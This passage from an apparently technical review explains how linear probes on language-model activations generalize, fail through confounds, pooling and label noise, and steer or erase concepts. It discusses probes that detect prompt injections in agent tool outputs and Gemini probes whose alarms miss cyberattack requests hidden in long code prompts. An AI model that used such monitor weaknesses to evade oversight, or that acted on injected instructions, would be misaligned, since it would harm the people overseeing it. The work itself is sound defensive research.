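A baseline that used only essay length and average sentence and word length also did worse on new collections, falling from 0.446 to 0.336. It had almost no access to topic, so part of the probes' drop may reflect differences between the collections that would hurt any predictor. The probes' lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what they had learned beyond length did not carry over. The study shows that accuracy fell and lists possible causes, but it does not show that the probes relied on a particular confound.

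Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied probes that generalized much better. The probes had to detect whether the latest result from one of an AI agent's tools contained an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The data came from 92 combinations of an attack, a set of agent instructions and a group of tasks. The researchers trained the probes on eight combinations and kept 16 for a strict test, in which the attack, the instructions and the tasks were all new. On this test, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight models. The researchers chose the layer for each model by its score on the same test, so these figures are slightly optimistic.

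Li and colleagues, who had worked with only 80 agent runs, warned that such probes may learn shortcuts in the dataset. Dong and colleagues also examined this warning, varying the size of the training set on Qwen3-8B and comparing AUROC on the training data with AUROC on the strict test. With few examples, training AUROC rose quickly while strict-test AUROC lagged. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, and 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909 on the strict test. Dong and colleagues use the gap as a proxy for reliance on shortcuts, so they take its narrowing as a sign that the probe relied on shortcuts less.

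But a gap can also come from memorising noise, which gets harder with more data. More data would also weaken a confound that has some exceptions, because it would add examples where the confound and the label disagree. A feature that always accompanies the attacks in the eight training combinations would stay just as reliable no matter how many examples the team drew from them. The narrowing gap is therefore better evidence about memorising than about confounds of that kind.

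A shortcut that works in both the training data and the strict test would produce no gap. The probes also reached 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks, so they probably don't rely on a quirk of the original benchmark. But every attack in these benchmarks is an instruction inside a tool's output, and the probes might detect any such instruction, harmless or not.

An analysis of the probes gives some support to this possibility. At each point where the probe gave a score, Dong and colleagues asked the model to choose between a statement and its opposite, for 128 statements. They ranked the statements by how well the model's answers matched both the probe's scores and the true labels. "Prompt-injection risk is present" ranked between 3rd and 87th across the eight models. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the top statement was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond."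 These are correlations, and Dong and colleagues note that the method depends on the list of statements and their wording. Emails with harmless requests, such as "please reply before Friday", would test the idea directly, because they contain a directive but no attack.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

A probe can fail on new data for reasons other than a shortcut, and each reason predicts a different result in some test.

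| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The probe relies on a confound | Change the confound and keep the concept fixed | The probe's score changes |
| The model represents the concept differently in the new domain | Train a probe on the new domain | It is accurate, but its direction differs from the old one |
| The label matched a combination with a feature that was constant in training | Add training examples in which that feature varies | The probe recovers when the feature changes |
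| The probe combines token scores badly on long inputs | Keep the direction and change how the scores are combined | The probe recovers without retraining |
| The labels are wrong or inconsistent | Relabel a sample of the probe's errors | Many of the "errors" turn out to be right |

If a probe trained on the new domain also fails, the layer may not represent the concept along any direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues regard this as the easier problem, because poor accuracy makes it obvious.

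### When the concept's direction depends on another feature

The second and third explanations are two descriptions of the same geometry. Let a be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for statements with "not". Suppose the activation is

h = m + a u_a + b u_b + ab u_ab

The product ab is +1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ, so u_ab is the direction of their XOR. If the training data contain no "not", b is always +1 and ab always equals a. The labels then fit the XOR as well as they fit truth, and the difference in means is 2(u_a + u_ab). Among negated statements, truth moves the activation by 2(u_a − u_ab) instead, so the gap between the scores of true and false statements is

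4(u_a + u_ab) · (u_a − u_ab) = 4(‖u_a‖² − ‖u_ab‖²)

The probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones if u_a is longer than u_ab. If u_ab is half as long as u_a and at right angles to it, the gap between their scores is 60% of its size in training. The term b u_b can also move the scores of all negated statements up or down together, which may put some of them on the wrong side of the threshold without changing their order. A fall in accuracy with an unchanged AUROC would suggest such a shift.

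One can describe the same activations by saying that the truth direction is u_a + u_ab in ordinary statements and u_a − u_ab in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark found this pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false city statements separated along one direction and their negations along the opposite direction. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers. In the formula, this means u_ab starts out longer than u_a, matches its length around layer 12 and ends up shorter. The directions also varied with model size, as "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and along a shared one in the 70-billion-parameter model.

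Text probability is close to an XOR of this kind, since it is high for true ordinary statements and false negated ones. A probe that had learned text probability would therefore make the same mistakes on these four kinds of statement as one that had learned a special form of truth. The passages with likely and unlikely endings help distinguish the two because they vary in probability without making factual claims. A probe trained on them was right about ordinary translations and worse than chance on negated ones, so its direction must overlap more with u_ab than with u_a. At least part of the XOR component in these models is thus text probability, or something close to it.

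The same problem could arise with any feature that happens to be constant in training, such as the language, the format of the prompt or the absence of spelling mistakes. A post from January 2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tests the claim that a language model that represents two features as directions also represents their XOR as a direction, even when it has no obvious use for it. The post's author thought the claim absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported it. One commenter suggested this happens because some neurons respond to both features and are closer to their maximum output when the second is present, so the first feature's effect on them depends on the second.

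Nobody can vary every feature that a training set holds constant, let alone every combination of them. If XOR directions were usually as long as the directions of the basic features, probes would rarely work outside their training domain. In larger models, probes transfer between statements about numbers, cities and translations, which suggests that the XOR directions involving truth are often shorter, but the negation results show at least one long XOR direction in a smaller model.

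### Pooling over long inputs

A probe can have a good direction and still fail because of how it combines the scores of many tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but in one test the researchers hid attack requests in very long prompts made mostly of code. Similarly built benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

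The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack request scores +4 and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.5 in a 200-token prompt, so the probe raises an alarm, but it falls to −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, and the probe misses the attack. An alternative called rolling exponential pooling keeps a running score, which at each token is the average of that token's score and the previous running score, and takes the highest value reached. In this example, that value is close to 4 at either length.

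| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long benign prompts | False alarms, benign security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, rolling exponential | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

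The rolling method trains its linear probe with ordinary averaging and changes only the pooling at test time. The improvement from 99.1% to 1.7% therefore shows that the learned direction picked out the attacks, and that averaging had diluted them. The first row alone might have suggested a shortcut, such as the probe having learned to treat code as harmless.

This caused more false alarms, because the highest score among hundreds of thousands of tokens is likely to be high even in benign text. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, also failed on long attacks unless Kramár and colleagues trained them on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. Training on short prompts gave almost the same result when the probe took attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and kept the highest average.

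The choice of token matters on short inputs too. Marks and Tegmark read activations at the full stop that ends each statement. When they used the last word instead, the top principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

### Wrong or inconsistent labels

If some labels in a dataset are wrong, even a probe that detects the concept perfectly will appear to fail on those examples. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results on their jailbreak prompts, although they believe real failures remain. Marks and Tegmark tested their truth probes partly on statements that people had labelled, and kept only those on which the labellers agreed. The set still includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true, although the correct label depends on whether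 the reader is thinking of botany or cooking. Marks and Tegmark therefore also trained a logistic regression probe on each test set to show what accuracy was attainable.

Labels can also be consistent within each source but differ between sources. In the essay collections that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used, an essay's level is sometimes the average of three raters' judgements, sometimes based on 37 people ranking pairs of essays, and in one case the level of the course the learner attended. A probe trained on eight collections may therefore learn a stricter or more lenient standard than the one used in the ninth.

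Such a difference can greatly lower the agreement score. On the Italian essays, which cluster at two levels, a probe that ranked every essay correctly but placed each one a level too high would score only 0.39. The shift would not affect the rank correlation within each collection, so that measure would distinguish a shifted standard from a probe that no longer tracked proficiency. Different standards are unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, because the probes' predictions on new collections also spread more evenly across the levels, which a constant shift would not cause.

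## Interventions: what happens when the probe's direction is added or removed

A probe's accuracy cannot show whether the rest of the network uses the information the probe detects, so researchers change the activations partway through the computation and observe the output. They can add the probe's direction, which should make the network behave as if the concept were present, or remove the activations' component along it, which should stop the network from using the concept. If the direction mixes the concept with a confound, either intervention changes both.

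### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that a model's answer depends on. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled statements, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time. In certain layers, copying the activation at the statement's last word or full stop moved the answer towards "TRUE".

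They then shifted these activations along each probe's direction while the model judged statements about what a Spanish word means. The shift θ is just long enough to move the average false statement to the probe's average score for true ones. To measure the effect, they take the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" and average it over true statements (PD⁺), over false statements (PD⁻) and over false statements with the shift added (PD⁻*). The normalised indirect effect is

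NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

If PD⁺ is 0.8, PD⁻ is −0.6 and the shift raises the PD of false statements to 0.1, the NIE is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. An NIE of 0 means that the shift had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that it made the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. The opposite test subtracts θ from true statements and swaps the roles of PD⁺ and PD⁻.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
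|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
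| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

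On the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction for cities had several times the effect of the logistic regression direction, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the two effects were nearly equal. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the translations, but on the smaller model it cut the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53.

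Logistic regression's tilt away from distractors explains part of its disadvantage, and the rule for the length of the shift adds to it. For a probe direction w, the rule gives

θ = [w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖²] w

For the difference in means, the shift is the whole mean difference. For any other direction w, the shift's length is the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between the two, and its component along the mean difference is that length times the cosine squared. If later layers responded in proportion to that component, a cosine of about 0.41 would be enough to reduce an effect of 0.77 to 0.13. Because the shifts in the table differ in length, the table shows which method gives the stronger intervention under this rule, not which direction is closer to the one the model uses.

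### A direction for likely text also works

The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that these interventions act on truth. Its direction comes from the passages with likely and unlikely endings, which made no factual claims. Yet it made the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true with an NIE of 0.70, almost as large an effect as that of the direction from cities.

Marks and Tegmark suggest the cause may be the strong correlation between truth and text probability among the translation statements, but they also list the result as an open question.

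Shifting the activations changes the answer only if later layers respond to the shift, so a correlation in the data cannot by itself explain a changed answer. Later layers might treat likely text as evidence of truth, or the direction for likely text might overlap with a separate truth direction. Negated translations could help distinguish these cases. If the model uses likelihood as evidence and corrects for the word "not", making a negated statement look likelier should push the answer towards "FALSE". If the two directions overlap instead, it should push the answer towards "TRUE".

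In either case, the experiment would have looked like a success to someone who believed that the direction represented truth.

### Removing a direction again and again

The best-known way to remove a concept with probes is iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe w to predict the concept.
2. Replace each activation h with h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w, so that the probe gives every example the same score.
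3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, and repeat until no probe can predict the concept.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model relies on a concept by using INLP to remove the concept from the model's representations. If the model then does worse at its task, the researcher concludes that it was using the concept.

This inference fails if the probe has picked up a confound. In the earlier training set of Spanish code at (1, 3) and English prose at (−1, −3), the max-margin probe had weights of 0.1 on code and 0.3 on language. Projecting out that direction moves both kinds of passage to (0, 0). A classifier that sorted passages by language alone would then have to guess, and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on code.

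Kumar and colleagues, whose lemma gives the conditions under which a max-margin probe uses a confound, tested INLP on "clean" classifiers, which are known not to use the concept. They trained each classifier only on examples that shared one value of the concept. They then froze it, applied INLP to the activations it reads and tracked its accuracy. A correct removal would leave the accuracy unchanged.

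In a synthetic dataset, the task was to say whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept was the sentence's length. Each label had its own features, which could predict it perfectly. The rate at which the two labels agreed ranged from 50% (no correlation) upwards. In every case the clean classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and faster when the labels agreed more often.

The eventual collapse is weak evidence by itself, since each projection removes a direction and enough of them destroy any activation. The dependence on the correlation is more informative, because it suggests that the probes were removing the task's features along with the concept. Three real datasets gave a similar pattern:

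- In MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody", accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero.
- In two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, it fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. With 80% agreement in the synthetic data, the clean classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP began. The early projections had mixed length into the features the classifier uses.

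Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score, for datasets where nobody can edit the concept directly. It compares a classifier f with a clean one on the conflict examples:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(conflict) / Acc_clean(conflict)|

If f gets 60% of the conflict examples right and a clean classifier gets 80%, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means f does as well on them as the clean classifier, and 1 means it gets all of them wrong. For a probe, the task and the concept swap roles. In the early projections, INLP's probes had scores close to 1 at every level of correlation, so they got most conflict examples wrong. Computing the score requires labels for both features and some conflict examples.

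### What it takes to erase a concept linearly

INLP needs many steps because it projects out the probe's direction rather than the difference between the class means. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. For a binary concept, neutralising the difference in means is therefore both necessary and sufficient to prevent linear prediction, as EleutherAI explains in a post about the result.

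One half of the proof replaces every activation with the mean of its class. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot raise the expected loss of a linear predictor. If the class means are equal, the replacement makes all activations identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant. The other half assumes that a constant is the best linear predictor under the cross-entropy loss. No small change in the weights can then lower the loss, which is only possible if the class means are equal.

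Projecting out a single probe direction w makes the class means equal only if w is parallel to their difference. In the earlier example with a distractor at an angle to truth, the mean difference was (2, 0) and the max-margin direction was (0.8, −0.6). Projecting out the max-margin direction leaves a mean difference of (0.72, 0.96), which is 60% as long as the original.

Many transformations equalise the means, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes with mean difference δ, its formula reduces to

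r(h) = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the overall mean and Σ the covariance of all the activations. The method reads the concept with the LDA filter w and subtracts along the pattern δ, the two directions that Haufe and colleagues distinguish.

The theorem covers only linear predictors, and its guarantee is exact only on the data used to compute δ. Information about an erased concept may still leak through a downstream classifier (*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, 2022).

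### Erasing a concept mixed with a confound

The theorem concerns the label, so LEACE erases whatever separates the means of the two labelled groups, including any confound. In the earlier example with 90% agreement, δ was (2, 4.8), mostly language. Applying the formula moves the typical passages as follows:

| Passage | Share of the data | Before (code, language) | After (code, language) |
|---|---|---|---|
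| Spanish code | 45% | (1, 3) | (−0.08, 0.42) |
| English code | 5% | (1, −3) | (0.69, −3.74) |
| English prose | 45% | (−1, −3) | (0.08, −0.42) |
| Spanish prose | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−0.69, 3.74) |

Code and prose now have the same mean, so the theorem's condition holds, but the intervention has also unintentionally damaged the language information. A classifier that uses the language coordinate was previously always right. Now the typical Spanish code passage lies only 0.42 above the threshold, and the noise that has spread from the code coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.83, so the classifier's accuracy falls to about 72%.

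The distinction between code and prose also survives the erasure. Among Spanish passages, code centres on 0.42 and prose on 3.74, four standard deviations apart. Anyone who knows which language a passage is in can still tell code from prose with 97.7% accuracy, the same as before the erasure.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. If two labels are correlated and the activations carry a linear signal for the first, then linear classifiers can detect the second either across all examples or among examples with the same first label. In the example, most code is Spanish, so code and prose can only have the same average language score if Spanish code scores lower than Spanish prose.

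In one set of hospital chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After researchers used LEACE to erase information about tubes from the activations, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure was incomplete even though an attacker who saw only the erased activations predicted tubes worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

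Their alternative equalises the means separately within each value of the other label. In the running example, the mean difference between code and prose in the same language is (2, 0), so it would remove code and leave language alone. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost after LEACE. It works only for a confound that the team has already identified and labelled, and it needs some conflict examples.

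### Detecting, steering and silencing

People who monitor language models with probes often want to use one direction to detect a behaviour, steer the model by adding or subtracting the direction, and suppress the behaviour by projecting the direction out at every token. An independent comparison from 2026 tested all three uses on refusal and sycophancy. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour, with AUROCs of at least 0.91 on held-out data, and all of them steered it, with stronger steering having larger effects, but projecting them out gave mixed results.

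| Model and behaviour | Difference in means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Silences | Silences |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Refusals rise by 3 points | Silences |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Silences | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Fails (AUROC 0.49) | Fails at three of four checkpoints |

The suggested explanation is that the difference in means sometimes consists largely of a confound, such as formality or sentence length. This was tested by removing the direction of largest within-class variance and recomputing the difference in means. For Gemma 2, the new direction had a cosine of 0.54 with the old one. Projecting out the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas projecting out the old one had raised them by 3. For Llama 3, the two directions were nearly identical.

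In the example with 90% agreement, the same check would work perfectly, because language has the largest variance within each class. The check cannot find a confound that always agrees with the label, since such a confound need not vary within a class. The comparison also used the same data to choose and test its threshold for trusting a direction. Silencing can also fail because later layers rebuild the signal.

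Sycophancy also shows a gap between steering and natural use in Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared runs in which instructions asked for sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. Steering along a sycophancy direction at layer 20 lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. They then took runs with the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of the layer-20 activations with the values from the matching non-sycophantic runs:

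- Replacing only the component along the direction removed 30% of the difference in the model's preference for sycophantic answers.
- Replacing everything except that component removed 49%.
- Replacing the whole activation removed 81%.

The direction therefore controls sycophancy, but most of what the instruction changed lies outside it. For refusal, by contrast, disabling the connections that build up the refusal direction by layer 15 made the model much less inclined to refuse. Restoring only the component along that direction reversed 94% of that drop.

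### Why a confounded direction can still steer

EleutherAI's post contains a theorem that explains why steering can work with an imperfect label. Suppose that a model bases its behaviour on a linear score β · h + α, possibly for a concept that is only correlated with the labelled one. If that score predicts the label better than any constant does, then

β · (μ₊ − μ₋) > 0

so adding the difference in means always raises the score. The proof uses the same replacement of examples by class means as the erasure theorem. If the dot product were zero or negative, the positive class would score no higher on average than the negative class, and the score could not beat a constant.

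Among all directions of a given length, the difference in means also has the best worst-case effect. Adding another direction can lower the score it was meant to raise. In the example of truth with a distractor at an angle, a model with β = (0.5, 1) has a score that predicts truth better than chance, but adding the logistic direction (0.8, −0.6) lowers the score by 0.2.

Because of this robustness, the difference in means is useful for steering, but successful steering is poor evidence about confounds. With δ = (2, 4.8) again, suppose one model decides whether a passage is code by its code coordinate, and another decides by its language coordinate alone. Adding δ raises the first model's score by 2 and the second's by 4.8. Both models move towards "code", so the team would count steering as a success in either case, and the effect would be larger in the model that relies on the confound.

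Steering along different directions can change a behaviour in similar ways, so a successful intervention does not identify a unique direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts. The directions differ, but steering along them has broadly similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports the same for seven ways of writing the training prompts, tested on 36 behaviours with Llama 2 7B Chat.

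That thesis also found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes separated well along the mean difference. Both measures help predict whether a vector will work, but neither rules out a confound. If every positive example were in Spanish and the negative ones were not, that shared difference in language would make the activation differences more alike and the classes easier to separate.

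Failed steering can be more informative. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But adding this direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues think the direction captured differences in prompt structure. Under the theorem's assumptions, adding it would have made the model more likely to refuse, so at least one of them must fail here. The model's later layers may not compute its tendency to refuse as a linear function of these activations, or its refusals may depend on something other than whether the place exists.

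A better test for a suspected confound is to steer with each feature separately. A team could use passages in which language and code vary independently to measure how Spanish shifts the model's activations, then add only that shift and check whether the model's answer to "Is this code?" changes. Side effects are another clue. If a direction meant to make a model write code also makes it write in Spanish, the direction includes language, even if it reliably produces code.
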